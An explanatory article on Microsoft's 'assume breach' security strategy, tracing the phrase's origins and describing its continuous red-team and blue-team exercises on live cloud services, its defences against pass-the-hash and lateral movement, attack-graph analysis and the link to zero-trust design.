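# Microsoft's "assume breach" strategy and its continuous red teaming

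## Where the phrase came from and what Microsoft meant by it (2008 to 2013)

"Assume breach" is the rule in computer security that a defender should plan as if an attacker will get in or is already inside. Microsoft says it has followed this rule as a named strategy since 2009. The company keeps permanent teams that attack and defend its live cloud services to prepare for real attacks. It uses the strategy alongside the older aim of keeping attackers out, which it calls "prevent breach".

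A breach means that somebody has gained access to a system or its data without permission. For a long time most organisations defended themselves by putting a firewall, a device that filters traffic, between the internet and their own network, and they largely trusted whatever was inside. But an attacker can often get in without defeating the firewall. An employee might type a password into a fake login page or plug an infected memory stick into a laptop, and the attacker then works inside the network with a legitimate user's access.

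William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, made one such case public in 2010 in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Defending a New Domain*. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive, which carried it into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems, ready to send data to servers under foreign control. Lynn called this the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Filters between those networks and the internet could not have stopped the code from getting in, because it arrived on a flash drive.

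Lateral movement is an intruder's passage from the first compromised account or machine to others. Microsoft's guidance for software teams gives the example of a developer's stolen login. The attacker can email colleagues from an address they trust and trick them into revealing their passwords. The attacker can also log on to other machines and, wherever the account has administrator rights, use a tool called mimikatz to extract passwords and keys from memory. These may give access to more machines, where the attacker can repeat the process. If the developer can change the source code, or the process that builds and releases it, the attacker can also insert code. Even a login that reaches only a test system may be enough if the live service depends on that system for anything. Most of these steps look like a real employee at work, so monitoring only the network's perimeter will miss them.

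The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from military exercises. A red team is a group of staff who attack their own organisation's systems using real attackers' methods. A blue team is a group of staff who detect, investigate and remove attackers, including the red team.

### The phrase before Microsoft took it up

In May 2008 a security manager started a blog called *Assume Breach* (2008). The blogger wrote in the introductory post that the title came from conversations with unnamed mentors in the trade, who had urged security staff to "assume the breach" when running a company's defences. So the phrase was already in spoken use, and Microsoft popularised it but did not coin it.

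The blogger, who had spent nearly a decade as a consultant, began by going through the standard defences, mostly with exasperation. Most of the firewalls the blogger had audited let any traffic out to any destination. Antivirus software blocked only what its makers already knew to be bad. Companies patched their office computers but not the old server that held their accounts. The blogger compared firewalls to the handkerchief that their mother tied over the kitchen tap to catch the mud during their childhood in Western Samoa. She boiled the water as well, and the blogger thought hardly anyone took an equivalent second step to protect their network.

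The assumption changed some of the blog's advice. Conventional practice was to encrypt traffic that crosses the internet first. The blogger would have started with the company's internal network, reasoning that an intruder who is already inside can easily listen there and that the largest batches of confidential data move between internal servers. Another post listed a talk on how to recover from a breach, which the blogger believed few people thought about once they had written a response plan.

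The idea is older than the blog. The National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) listed "blocking and limiting the impact of compromise" as the first category of its proposed research agenda, and that category included containing breaches. By the end of 2010, eWeek had described the assumption that one's organisation will be compromised as "old advice".

### Intelligence officials say it in public

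The occasion for that remark was a speech on 16 December 2010 by Debora Plunkett, head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) directorate that protects national security information. "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," Plunkett told a forum, according to Fox News' *NSA Speaks Out on WikiLeaks, Cybersecurity*. She said that the most sophisticated attackers would go unnoticed and that the government could not trust components that somebody might already have compromised. She also talked about auditing systems for intrusions and placing sensors inside the infrastructure. The website WikiLeaks had just begun to publish some 250,000 US diplomatic cables, and the suspected source was an army private, whom a perimeter defense would not have kept out. Plunkett declined to discuss that case.

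Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, went further at the same event. He said an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every significant one.

Michael Hayden, who had directed both the NSA and the CIA, became the official whom later writers on the subject quoted most readily. In *Hayden*, an early television interview with Spencer Michels, he said that good defences could make a target less attractive, raise the cost of an attack and drive off many attackers, though probably not all of them. He was blunter in 2012, when he said, "Fundamentally, if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in." O'Reilly's *Assume breach* treats that sentence as the core of the approach. In the fuller quotation that Microsoft prints in its guidance, Hayden also says he tells clients that they are almost certainly penetrated already.

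James Peery of Sandia National Laboratories, which helps look after the US nuclear arsenal, gave perhaps the clearest statement of the idea in this period at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Cybersecurity Research and Development* (2012). Peery said people still hoped to build computer systems that nobody could attack, even though nobody expects to keep every spy out of the country. Researchers should instead, in Peery's view, assume that an adversary is already on the network and the machines, and work out how to operate and protect the data anyway. Peery still saw value in defences at the edge, because an attacker who cannot come in through the internet gateway has to tamper with the supply chain instead, which costs much more.

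At the same hearing, Kaigham Gabriel, acting director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, compared patching and similar measures to treading water in the middle of the ocean, which is the right thing to do but eventually tires a swimmer who has no other plan.

McConnell stated as fact that attackers are already inside. IEEE Spectrum's *Every Major US Company Already Compromised by Chinese Hackers, Says Former Official* reported a similar claim by Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, who said that China had penetrated every major company in the United States. An outsider has no good way to check either claim. Plunkett and Peery were mainly proposing a planning assumption, which requires much less evidence. It is worth making so long as an intrusion is reasonably likely and would be harmful, even if nobody is in the network today. Microsoft's strategy is also a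 planning assumption.

### Microsoft's definition

The 2009 date comes from a later post on the company's Azure blog, in which Microsoft says that the strategy "called Assume Breach" goes back to that year and that a red team and a blue team have carried it out. The company wrote this recollection after 2016, and it does not establish how much of the programme existed at the start. The public record is firmer from 2012. On 28 February of that year, Scott Charney, who led Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, presented a paper at the RSA security conference. He argued that, besides preventing attacks and recovering from them, systems should let defenders detect a successful attacker quickly and contain the damage. Microsoft (2012) summed this up in its announcement as "protect, detect, contain and recover".

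The company's fullest written definition appears in its documentation for cloud customers. There Microsoft describes assume breach as a way of thinking that guides spending, design and daily operations, and that limits trust by treating all applications, services, identities and networks, internal ones too, as insecure and already compromised. For the practical difference between the two strategies, Microsoft's guidance for software teams sorts seven practices into two groups:

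| Prevent breach | Assume breach |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | War games between a red and a blue team |
| Code review | Central monitoring of security records |
| Testing for security flaws | Penetration testing of the live site |
| The security development lifecycle | |

The left-hand column is mostly work on software before customers use it. A threat model sets out who might attack a system and how. In a code review, another engineer checks the code for mistakes. The security development lifecycle is Microsoft's procedure for building such checks into each stage of a product. The right-hand column concerns a service already running. In a war game, a red team attacks a system while a blue team defends it. Central monitors gather records from many machines in one place, where an intruder's trail is easier to see. A live-site penetration test attacks the production service rather than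 a test copy. A conference slide in *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) lists the same seven practices in the same two groups, so the division seems to have been stable inside the company.

The two sides overlap somewhat. A penetration test is on the right, but it also helps keep later attackers out when engineers close the holes it finds.

### The case for moving effort

The argument begins with what volume 12 of Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* (2012) called determined adversaries. Most malicious software spreads to whatever it can reach, but these attackers choose a particular victim, change technique when an attempt fails, and return even after the victim has discovered them. The report concluded that hardening the perimeter is not a sufficient defence against them. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the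 chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn, but a defender who must stop every attempt is still in a poor position against an opponent who can keep trying.

An intruder who has entered a network usually still has to find the valuable data, gain the rights to read it and get it out, and each step takes time and leaves traces. A defender who notices early, or who has slowed movement inside the network, may lose one laptop instead of the customer database. In advice published that April, Microsoft (2012) presented containment as a way to buy time by restricting where administrators' credentials are available and cutting unnecessary connections between machines.

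A response plan that nobody has practised is likely to fail when it is needed, because attackers react to it. John Walton, the principal security manager for Microsoft's Office 365 service, explained this at a Sydney conference covered in iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*. He said attackers notice when defenders start to respond, and either leave and come back later or plant back doors all over the system. A slow or clumsy clean-up can therefore leave them better established than before. Microsoft bases this argument on its own experience and offers no comparison between companies that rehearsed and companies that did not. The argument is still plausible, and fire drills rest on much the same reasoning.

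If these steps hold, a defender who spends nearly everything on prevention should move some of the money and practice to detection, response and recovery. Walton said most of his own budget had gone to prevention before he changed course. The argument does not establish how much to move, and some of Microsoft's own evidence favours prevention. The *Security Intelligence Report* that described determined adversaries also covered Conficker, a worm that spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008. In the last quarter of 2011, the worm still infected or attacked 1.7 million computers. Over three weeks of data, 60% of the incidents involved either the logged-in user's credentials or passwords from a list of weak ones, and another 20% used the flaw on machines that still lacked the fix. Many organisations in 2012 would have gained more from better passwords and prompt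 updates than from a red team.

In Microsoft's guidance, the stock reply to a sceptical manager who says the company has never had a breach is "How would you know?" The reply is fair, but if a year without a detected breach is no evidence against an intrusion, it is also no guide to how much to spend on finding one. Exercises partly solve this problem, because they measure how long defenders take to notice an intruder who is known to be there.

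Microsoft says that its strategy "wasn't born from an actual breach" of any of its enterprise or cloud services, and that the company acted because it saw many others breached despite every effort at prevention. Only Microsoft can confirm the claim, but it fits the timing, since the warnings were circulating by 2009.

### Did Microsoft give up on prevention?

In his Sydney talk, Walton said, "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it," and described the aim as slowing attackers down and speeding up the response. But in its cloud documentation, Microsoft calls prevention "a critical part of any organization's operations" and says that companies must test it continuously and add to it. In a later description of its defences, Microsoft (2019) says it is confident in its protections but assumes that adversaries will get past them.

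Microsoft's actions fit the written version. Walton's list of the investments that follow from assuming breach starts with deploying patches quickly, which is prevention, and continues with changing passwords and certificates often, which locks out anyone who has stolen an old one. Prevention is also the first of the four headings in the April 2012 advice. Microsoft tells software teams to review their code and fix what they can find before they hold a first war game. Walton was most likely describing the blue team's task during an exercise, where the defenders take the red team's entry as given and try to catch it.

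## How Microsoft's red and blue teams attack and defend the live cloud (2013 to 2016)

Walton described Microsoft's exercises at the Australian Information Security Association's conference in Sydney on 10 October 2013, judging by the story dates in iTnews' *AISA 2013* (2013). His staff had started with a tabletop exercise, where people from across the business talk through how they would handle an imagined attack. They then set a red team and a blue team to work on the real infrastructure.

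Microsoft released a whitepaper on the programme, *Microsoft Enterprise Cloud Red Teaming*, on 11 November 2014. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Red Teaming* (2014), the practices were years old but most customers did not know about them. Microsoft updated the paper in February 2016, and in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, the Azure security manager Tom Shinder repeated the case for moving resources towards detection and response. Microsoft's current documentation describes the same programme step by step, but it uses newer product names, such as Microsoft 365 for Office 365, so some of the practices may also be newer than 2016.

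### An exercise from both sides

Microsoft has a full-time red team and a full-time blue team for Office 365, its online email and office software, and another pair for Azure, which rents out computing power and storage. Each red team attacks the live service without warning the engineers who build it or the staff who run it, because people watch more closely when they expect an attack.

Microsoft's *Red vs. Blue*, an undated feature apparently from 2016, describes an exercise through the leaders of Office 365's red and blue teams. The red team, led by Travis Rhodes, might get in by stealing passwords, sending the service's operators phishing emails tailored to them, or using cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in another user's browser. Once inside, the team gains an insider's privileges, moves laterally and keeps a way back in. It hides its traces and changes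 tactics when something fails. The attack might end when the team holds domain administrator rights, which give control of the accounts and machines in a Windows network. In Walton's exercises the goal was "the secrets". The team also copied data out, but only fake data and Microsoft's own.

Matt Swann led the blue team. Servers around the world sent it records of program starts, logons and network activity through a central data system. Walton said his defenders analysed hundreds of terabytes a day, far more than people can read, so Swann built a statistical model of what accounts and servers normally do. He then looked into events that had not happened before and were not happening anywhere else. The service is so large that one server behaving oddly stands out among thousands doing the same job. But many odd events are harmless, so people still have to investigate them.

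Microsoft's documentation lists seven tasks for the blue team. Suppose that the red team uses an operator's stolen password to log on to a server which that operator has never touched. The blue team must then:

1. gather the evidence, here the record of the logon;
2. recognise it as a possible sign of a breach;
3. alert the engineers and operators responsible for the server;
4. decide whether the alert deserves investigation, since the operator may simply have changed jobs;
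5. find out how far the breach extends, for example which other machines the account has reached;
6. plan how to contain the intruder or remove them;
7. carry out the plan and recover.

The team needs to know the extent of the breach before it resets the stolen password, because an intruder who holds three other passwords would otherwise stay inside.

Nobody tells the blue team whether an intruder is a colleague, so it treats an attack as real until it can attribute it to the red team. This way it practises the whole response and has no excuse to dismiss a real attack as another drill. Rhodes said the cat-and-mouse game really starts at detection, when the red team tries to keep reaching data while the blue team tries to evict it.

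When the blue team notices nothing within a set time, Walton said, the red team triggers a response on purpose. The responders still get practice this way.

At the end, the red team hands over a list of what it attacked, and the blue team hands over a list of what it found. Walton's first priority was the difference between the two lists, because anything the red team did that the blue team missed is a gap in detection. Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing* explains that the teams then fix the flaws together, and the red team tries the same flaws again in its next attack. This tests whether the repairs work and whether the defenders now notice the attempt.

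In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *The Art and Science of Microsoft's Red Team* (2025), Craig Nelson, who leads the red team, recommended that people who receive its findings ask "why" five times in a row to look past the first symptom. The underlying cause may be unclear ownership or a mistaken design assumption, and in a large cloud the same weakness usually exists in many other places. Nelson estimated that teams appreciate the findings about 80% of the time.

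A successful attack also helps to persuade people. Walton's team could tell managers how it had broken in, how long it had been inside and what it now held, which they can grasp more easily than a list of technical flaws.

### Limits on the attackers

An attack on a live service could harm the people who use it. Microsoft's sample rules of engagement therefore forbid the red team from affecting any system's availability, accessing external customers' data, significantly weakening existing protections or deliberately destroying anything. The team must also guard the passwords and details of security flaws it collects, because they would be very useful to a real attacker. Under a separate code of conduct, it may compromise no more than it needs to reach its target. If an employee falls for a trick, the team shares the lesson without naming the employee.

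Each cloud customer has a tenant, a separate space within the shared service. The red team attacks Microsoft's own tenants but not customers', and it tries to break through the boundaries between tenants. It can therefore look for a flaw that would expose one customer to another, and it does not have to open any customer's files to do so.

Microsoft also has to trust its red team. Walton said that the company checks the members' backgrounds and records everything they do, which protects them as well as the business. If something breaks during an exercise, the record can show whether the red team caused it.

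Because the red team must not destroy anything, the exercises cannot fully test how well the service would recover if a real attacker wiped servers or encrypted them for ransom. Microsoft would have to rehearse such an attack on a copy of the service.

### Who gets there first

Walton's team measured the "mean time to pwnage", in effect the average time the red team took to reach its goal. "Pwnage" is hacker slang for taking control of a system. In *Red vs. Blue*, Microsoft describes two measures for the attackers, the time to compromise an asset and the time to full compromise.

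The main measures for the defenders are the mean time to detect a breach and the mean time to recover from it. Walton also timed how long the blue team took to contain the breach, fix it and identify how the attackers got in. He wanted recovery within hours, or days at most, and regarded months or years as failure.

The clocks need exact starting points, and Adobe's red team gives some in *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, updated in February 2026. Its time to detection runs from an action that should set off an alert until responders receive the alert. Time to containment runs from the alert until responders block the channel that controls the compromised machines, so that the attacker can take no further action. Eviction takes longer because it requires finding and removing every foothold.

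Shinder's *Lessons Learned* gives the aim of the whole response as containing a breach before the attacker can do damage or steal data. Let *D* be the time from the red team's first foothold until the blue team detects the breach, *C* the further time until the blue team contains it, and *T* the time the red team needs to get from its first foothold to its target if nobody interferes. The defenders protect the target if *D* + *C* < *T*.

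Here are three invented exercises, with all times in hours:

| Invented exercise | Detection (*D*) | Containment (*C*) | *D* + *C* | Time needed to reach target (*T*) | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 100 | Defenders win by 70 hours |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 30 | Attackers win by 6 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 10 | Attackers win by 4 hours |

The blue team loses two exercises out of three, even though on average it detects and contains an attack in about 27 hours and the red team needs about 47 hours to succeed. The averages hide large differences between the exercises. The blue team detects the third attack fastest but still loses. In the first exercise it takes ten times as long to notice the intruder, but it wins easily because the target is so hard to reach.

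In the table's third exercise, faster detection alone cannot stop the attack in time, because containment takes longer than the attack. The defenders could cut containment to under eight hours, perhaps by automating it, or redesign the system so that the attackers need more than four extra hours.

Mean time to pwnage is harder to obtain than the other numbers because the red team never reaches its target when the blue team wins. The 100 hours in the first exercise could therefore only be an estimate. A company that calculates the mean from successful attacks alone leaves out many of the slow ones and makes its service look weaker than it is.

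Comparisons over time also depend on how hard the attacks are. A blue team may improve and still record worse times because the red team has improved more. Adobe therefore scores the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5. Getting in with a trivial, publicly known technique may score 1, and getting in through a complex, unreported flaw may score 5.

Neither iTnews's report of Walton's talk nor Microsoft's documentation gives actual times from an exercise. Microsoft may well have improved between 2013 and 2016, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

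### Keeping up the pressure

In *Red vs. Blue*, Microsoft uses "war game" only for an event that has a start and an end and that everyone knows about beforehand, and contrasts it with the red team's unannounced attacks. Elsewhere, Microsoft uses the term more broadly.

Unannounced attacks only work as a test if they can come at any time, so the blue team is always on call, and an alert in the middle of the night may come from the red team. A full-time red team can spend weeks planning an attack and use what it learns in the next one.

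The red team can carry out only so many attacks by hand, so it built a tool that launches small attacks automatically. The tool runs repeatedly in selected Microsoft 365 environments, using a set of predefined attacks that the company keeps expanding. The blue team knows what response each attack should produce and compares it with what the monitoring system reports. If a simulated password theft set off an alert last month but sets off none after a software update, the update has probably broken the detection, and the team learns this before a real thief can benefit.

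The tool can only try attacks that somebody has already programmed, and it does not run everywhere. It is best at confirming that existing defences still work, which leaves the human red team more time to look for new attacks.

In The BlueHat Podcast's *Craig Nelson on Simulating Attacks with Microsoft’s Red Team* (2024), Nelson described plans to extend this approach. The red team already finds routes an attacker could take by building graphs of how the parts of the cloud connect. Nelson expected AI systems to use these graphs and write attack scripts, which other code would run continuously.

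The two teams sometimes work together in what Microsoft calls "purple team" exercises, where selected attackers and defenders share information during the attack. These exercises cannot test whether defenders would detect a surprise attack, but a defender who sees no sign of the attack can immediately ask the attacker what should have appeared on the screen.

### War games for software teams

Few organisations can employ permanent attackers. Microsoft's guidance for software teams describes a smaller version in which the organisation's own engineers act as both attackers and defenders. It says the red team should include developers who know the code well and, if possible, a penetration testing specialist. The blue team should consist of people who run the systems and know what records those systems keep.

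The red team will probably win the early rounds with simple methods. It might find a badly protected password, trick a colleague by email, or use SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a form meant only for ordinary text. Microsoft warns that the blue team may be demoralised at first. It advises teams to take plenty of time between rounds and to start the next only when everyone is confident they have learned all they can from the last.

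After a few rounds, the easy routes should be gone, so the red team needs more sophisticated techniques and may bring in outside experts. Over time, the red team should take much longer to reach its goals and will often have to combine several flaws to achieve even a limited effect. By then, the blue team should be catching attempts as they happen.

These exercises help only if someone fixes the problems they find. Microsoft tells teams to put every finding on a to-do list and agree deadlines. Severe risks come first, while minor ones might wait for two sprints, the short periods in which many software teams plan their work. The teams should also report their findings to the whole organisation, because otherwise the red team could keep succeeding with the same stolen password.

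Microsoft says it learned from its war games not to underestimate phishing (deceptive messages used to obtain passwords or access) and to strictly control who can use the system for building and releasing software.

### "Crashers"

On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Nelson described an operation from many years earlier, code-named "Crashers". The red team had to enter a particular Microsoft building to reach a valuable target, which Nelson did not identify. A real group of Xbox hackers, whose activities had included physical intrusions at Microsoft, inspired the operation.

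The team first broke into the building's camera systems and watched how the place operated. It identified the biometric hand readers at the entrance from pictures and bought the same model to rehearse with. It then prepared an attack on the heavily isolated system that supported the building. The attack took months to plan. It involved manipulating tokens, the data that proves a user's identity to a computer, and causing a fault at exactly the right moment in the identity check.

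On the day of the attack, a member of the team scanned her hand at the secure entrance while her colleagues watched through the cameras. The data that the team had inserted did not work as planned, and the guard saw an error on his screen. He took it for a technical problem and let her in through a side door meant for emergencies.

A few hours later, engineers investigated the faulty application, realised that an intruder or the red team had tampered with it and worked out what had happened. They did this quickly, but the attacker had already entered the building. Microsoft afterwards changed much of its physical security, including how it connects to the identity system and how well the company isolates some of the infrastructure.

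Nelson is the only source for this story. If it is accurate, it shows why a red team attacks a whole chain of defences. A test of the door system alone might have counted the error as a success for the defenders, because the forged data did not pass cleanly. The attacker got in because the equipment seemed to be faulty and a guard reasonably wanted to help.

The operation also suggests that Microsoft gives its own specialists more freedom than it recommends for others. Its sample code of conduct for war games has a rule against printing fake badges, and a forged biometric record is a more elaborate kind of fake badge.

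### How this differs from a penetration test

In a conventional penetration test, testers spend a fixed period looking for ways to break into a particular application, then report what they find. Microsoft still uses such tests. According to its training material, service teams test their own applications at least every six months, and certified outside testers examine Microsoft 365 once a year. The outside testers work partly from a standard list of the most serious risks to web applications.

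Nelson compared the two approaches on The BlueHat Podcast by imagining a bank. While engineers are designing the vault, testers check that it resists the attack methods known at the time. The red team later plays a robber, who has to get into the bank, learn the employees' routines, avoid the alarms, open the vault and escape with the money unnoticed. The robbery may succeed even if the vault is excellent.

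A penetration test mainly finds ways in, and its result applies to the system as it stood during the test. Engineers may change the system the following week, and attackers may invent a new technique. The red team also looks for ways in, but a major priority is to test how soon the defenders notice it once it is inside and whether they can remove it. A yearly test that ends with a list of flaws provides little evidence about either.

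However, red teaming is a poor substitute for the earlier tests. Nelson warned against focusing on it too much, because by the time a red team finds a flaw in a live service, customers already face the risk and the repair costs much more than it would have at the design stage.

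## Limiting lateral movement and the spread into zero trust (2012 to 2022)

In its advice from 2012 onwards, Microsoft increasingly treated "assume breach" as a design rule as well as a reason to hold exercises. Under this rule, engineers should build a system so that an intruder who takes over one account or machine can reach little else. If a red team gets from one stolen password to a customer database, the blue team may have been too slow, but the system also has a design flaw.

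### One stolen login

Microsoft follows its example of the developer's stolen login with a list of defences. The table below matches these defences to the attacker's routes, based on what each defence does. It also includes just-in-time access, which Microsoft recommends elsewhere.

| What the login opens | What the attacker can do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Email to colleagues | Trick them into revealing their passwords | Multifactor authentication |
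| Other machines | Log on, extract more passwords, repeat | No local administrator accounts; protection for passwords held in memory |
| Source code | Insert code, or find passwords left in it | Code review; secrets in a vault |
| The build and release system | Insert code or run scripts | Strict limits on who can change it |
| The test environment | Attack production through anything it takes from test | Separate subscriptions; no trust in test |
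| Production | Almost anything | Just-in-time access; dedicated administrator workstations |

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. If a colleague types a password into a fake login page, the attacker cannot log in with the password alone. The attacker might still get in if the colleague opens an infected attachment.

A vault is a protected store for secrets, meaning passwords, keys, certificates and tokens. A program fetches a secret from the vault when it needs it, so nobody has to write the secret into the code. Microsoft also advises teams to avoid keeping duplicates. After a breach, a team must find and change every copy of a secret while the intruder is still at work. Programs that fetch a secret while running can pick up a new one at any time, but a secret built into a release usually stays in use until the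 next release.

With just-in-time access, administrators have no permanent rights over production. They request the rights they need for a specific job, and those rights expire. An attacker who steals an administrator's login while no rights are active may therefore be unable to reach anything important. A dedicated administrator workstation is a separate computer for powerful accounts, without email or web browsing, the usual ways for malicious code to arrive.

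Test systems need their own rule because people protect them less. Engineers may give them weak passwords, leave them running after a project ends and let many colleagues in. This does little harm until the live service depends on a test system, for example by downloading a component from a test server or accepting a test account as an administrator. Microsoft's rule is that "Production should never trust anything in test." Separate Azure subscriptions, which are containers with their own resources and permissions, help to enforce it because rights in one need not carry over to another. The rule is hard to keep across a large company, as Microsoft found in January 2024, when it discovered intruders who had started from an old test tenant.

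### The pass-the-hash papers

Microsoft worked out much of this approach in two papers about "pass-the-hash" attacks. Windows stores a hash of each password, a value calculated from the password that is hard to turn back into it. For some network logons, the hash alone is enough to prove the user's identity. In a pass-the-hash attack, an intruder with administrator rights on one computer copies the hashes stored there and uses them to log on to other computers without learning a password.

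*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft Techniques* (Jungles, Margosis et al., 2012) explained why Microsoft could not simply issue a fix. Windows keeps login data so that people do not have to retype their password for every mailbox and shared folder. Because Windows must be able to retrieve the data, an attacker with full control of the computer can retrieve it too. If Microsoft hid the data elsewhere, attackers would update their tools to find it.

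They recommended three main measures:

1. Keep powerful accounts off ordinary computers. An attacker can only steal login data that is present on the machine, so a domain administrator who never logs on to office laptops leaves nothing there to take.
2. Stop local administrator accounts from logging on over the network, or give each one a different password. Many companies set up every computer with the same local password. This produces the same hash on each, so one stolen hash opens them all.
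3. Use the firewall built into Windows to block incoming connections to workstations, except from trusted sources such as the help desk.

Jungles and colleagues rated all three "Excellent" against the attack, but rated multifactor authentication only "Minimal". This is compatible with Microsoft's recommendation of multifactor authentication against the stolen developer login, because a second factor stops a stranger who has only the password. After the user has logged on, however, Windows proves the user's identity to other computers with a hash or a ticket, which an intruder on the same machine can steal regardless of how the user logged on. The ratings appear to be expert judgement rather than experimental results.

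The second paper, *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014), turned the advice into a design for a whole network. It began with the words "Assume breach" and called for a shift "from prevention alone to containment after breach". It compared a network to a ship with compartments, where one leak does not sink the ship.

Microsoft's model divides administrators into three tiers. Tier 0 controls the domain, and through it every account and machine. Tier 1 controls servers, and tier 2 controls workstations and other users' devices. Someone who works in two tiers needs two accounts with different passwords. An account may not control anything in a higher tier or log on to a computer in a lower one.

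If a tier 0 administrator logs on to a colleague's infected laptop with her tier 0 account to repair it, malicious code on the laptop can steal her login data and let the attacker take over the company's network. The tier rules require her to use a tier 2 account, which limits the attacker to control of workstations at most.

The tiers also make detection easier. Without them, an administrator's logon to a laptop looks like normal work, but once the company forbids such logons, even one attempt justifies an alert.

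These measures slow administrators' work, and Jungles and colleagues warned that people work around systems that are hard to use. They recommended watching administrators at work and cutting the number of steps in common tasks. They wanted several layers of obstacles because they expected a determined attacker to capture some credentials anyway. Ten years after the first paper, Microsoft said the attack techniques were still relevant.

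### Lists and graphs

To limit lateral movement, a company has to know which routes attackers could take. John Lambert, who leads Microsoft's threat intelligence work, addressed this in an April 2015 post titled *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. He added that attackers would win as long as this difference remained.

Defenders typically keep a list of their machines, rank it by importance and protect the top entries best. An attack graph shows machines and accounts as points, with a link from one to another if whoever controls the first can take control of the second. An attacker gains control of an unimportant point and looks for a path to a valuable one.

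Here is an invented example:

any of ten laptops → help desk account → management server → administrator's account → customer database

The help desk account logs on to all ten laptops, so an attacker on any of them can steal its credentials. The account also has administrator rights on the management server, where the database administrator often logs on.

A defender working from a list might harden the database and then the laptops. Hardening the database does not help much, because the attacker arrives with an administrator's valid login. Making nine laptops impossible to break into still leaves a path to the database through the tenth. Removing the help desk account's rights on the management server blocks that path from all ten, and the help desk can still repair laptops. The attacker can still use the account to take over all ten laptops, which is bad but much better than losing the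 database.

One cut is enough here because there is only one route. In Lambert's example, an attacker starts on a server that hundreds of people use and waits for their logins. Two of those users are administrators, each on a different workstation. Each workstation exposes a different account with administrator rights on the valuable machine. A defender who cuts one route leaves the other open. A large network may have thousands of routes, too many to trace by hand.

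Lambert's recommended reading included *Heat-ray*, a paper from Microsoft's own research division in which Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) started from the premise that defenders must expect a few of their machines to be compromised. They coined the term "identity snowball attack" for an attack in which an intruder uses the accounts on one machine to take over others, then repeats the process with the accounts found there. They built attack graphs of an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, and found that an attacker could use almost any machine to take over many others.

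Their system, Heat-ray, searches the graph for a small number of links whose removal would cut off many machines, and proposes removing them to an administrator. The administrator rejects changes that would stop people doing their jobs and accepts others. Heat-ray learns from these choices and proposes a new set of changes. After a few hours of an administrator's time, the system had found changes that would cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation.

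Many of the changes fixed mundane problems. People had moved to new jobs and kept their old rights, or somebody had opened a machine to a large group for a presentation and forgotten to close it. Automated scripts logged on to many machines with one powerful account, so an intruder on any of those machines could steal the account. Dunagan and colleagues fixed one such script with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

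The 96% comes from an analysis of one organisation's settings, not from attacks on it. The graph contained logins, group memberships and administrator rights, but a real attacker can also use software flaws or reused passwords. The result is still strong evidence that a few well-chosen changes can greatly limit lateral movement. The graph needs protection too, because an attacker could use it to plan a break-in.

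Lambert's slogan exaggerates somewhat. Defenders still need lists, for example to know which machines lack a security update, and drawing the graph requires an inventory. Lambert also thought defenders could gain the advantage, because they can see their whole network while an attacker has to explore it piece by piece.

### The Green Team

A red team may keep finding the same kind of flaw in different services. In 2016, Microsoft set up a "Green Team" in Azure to deal with whole classes of flaw, especially those that lead to breaches. The Green Team works with the red and blue teams to find the underlying cause.

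Microsoft's published example is a developer who types a database password into a program's source code because that is the quickest way to connect the program to the database. Anyone who can read the code can then use the database. In graph terms, this adds a link from every reader of the code to the database, and the link may not appear in any inventory.

The Green Team contributed to tools that find such passwords and help developers remove them. It also looked for a way to stop developers from adding new ones, which they would keep doing as long as this was the easiest way to work. Microsoft already required them to use a vault, and the team found out why that was inconvenient. A program had to prove its identity before the vault would release a password, so the developer had to register the program, create another credential for it and write extra code. The developer still had to protect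 the credential that opened the vault.

The team solved this with a library, which is ready-made code that other programs can use. While a developer writes and tests a program, the library uses the developer's existing login to open the vault. When the program runs in Azure, the library switches to an identity that Azure manages. The developer no longer has to create or store a credential for the vault.

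Microsoft reported over a million downloads of the library in a year, which suggests that developers found it useful, but did not report how many passwords had disappeared from its own code. On The BlueHat Podcast in 2024, the red team's leader, Craig Nelson, still counted exposed credentials, including those in source code, on developers' workstations and in logs, among the main causes of breaches. He said Microsoft had "come a long, long way" internally and that he still saw the problem elsewhere.

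### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security design that checks each request instead of trusting users, devices or networks because of their location. It resembles Microsoft's containment rules but has a separate origin. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard US government description, traces the idea to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 publicised the case against relying on a network's outer boundary. It also mentions a US defence project called "black core". John Kindervag coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester in 2010, a year after the date Microsoft gives for the start of its own strategy.

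Rose and colleagues, writing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compare the older design to an airport, where passengers go through one security check and can then walk freely around the departure area because everyone there counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checks closer to each resource and makes the trusted area as small as possible. One component decides whether to allow a request, using the organisation's rules and information about the user and device, and another opens or blocks the connection. Access to one resource does not automatically give access to the next.

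"Assume breach" became part of zero trust design. Microsoft's zero trust guidance has three principles: verify explicitly, use least-privilege access and assume breach. Least privilege means giving people and programs only the rights they need for their task. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (February 2021) also lists three: "never trust, always verify", "assume breach" and "verify explicitly". The agency describes assuming breach as operating as though an adversary is already present, denying access by default and monitoring everything for suspicious activity.

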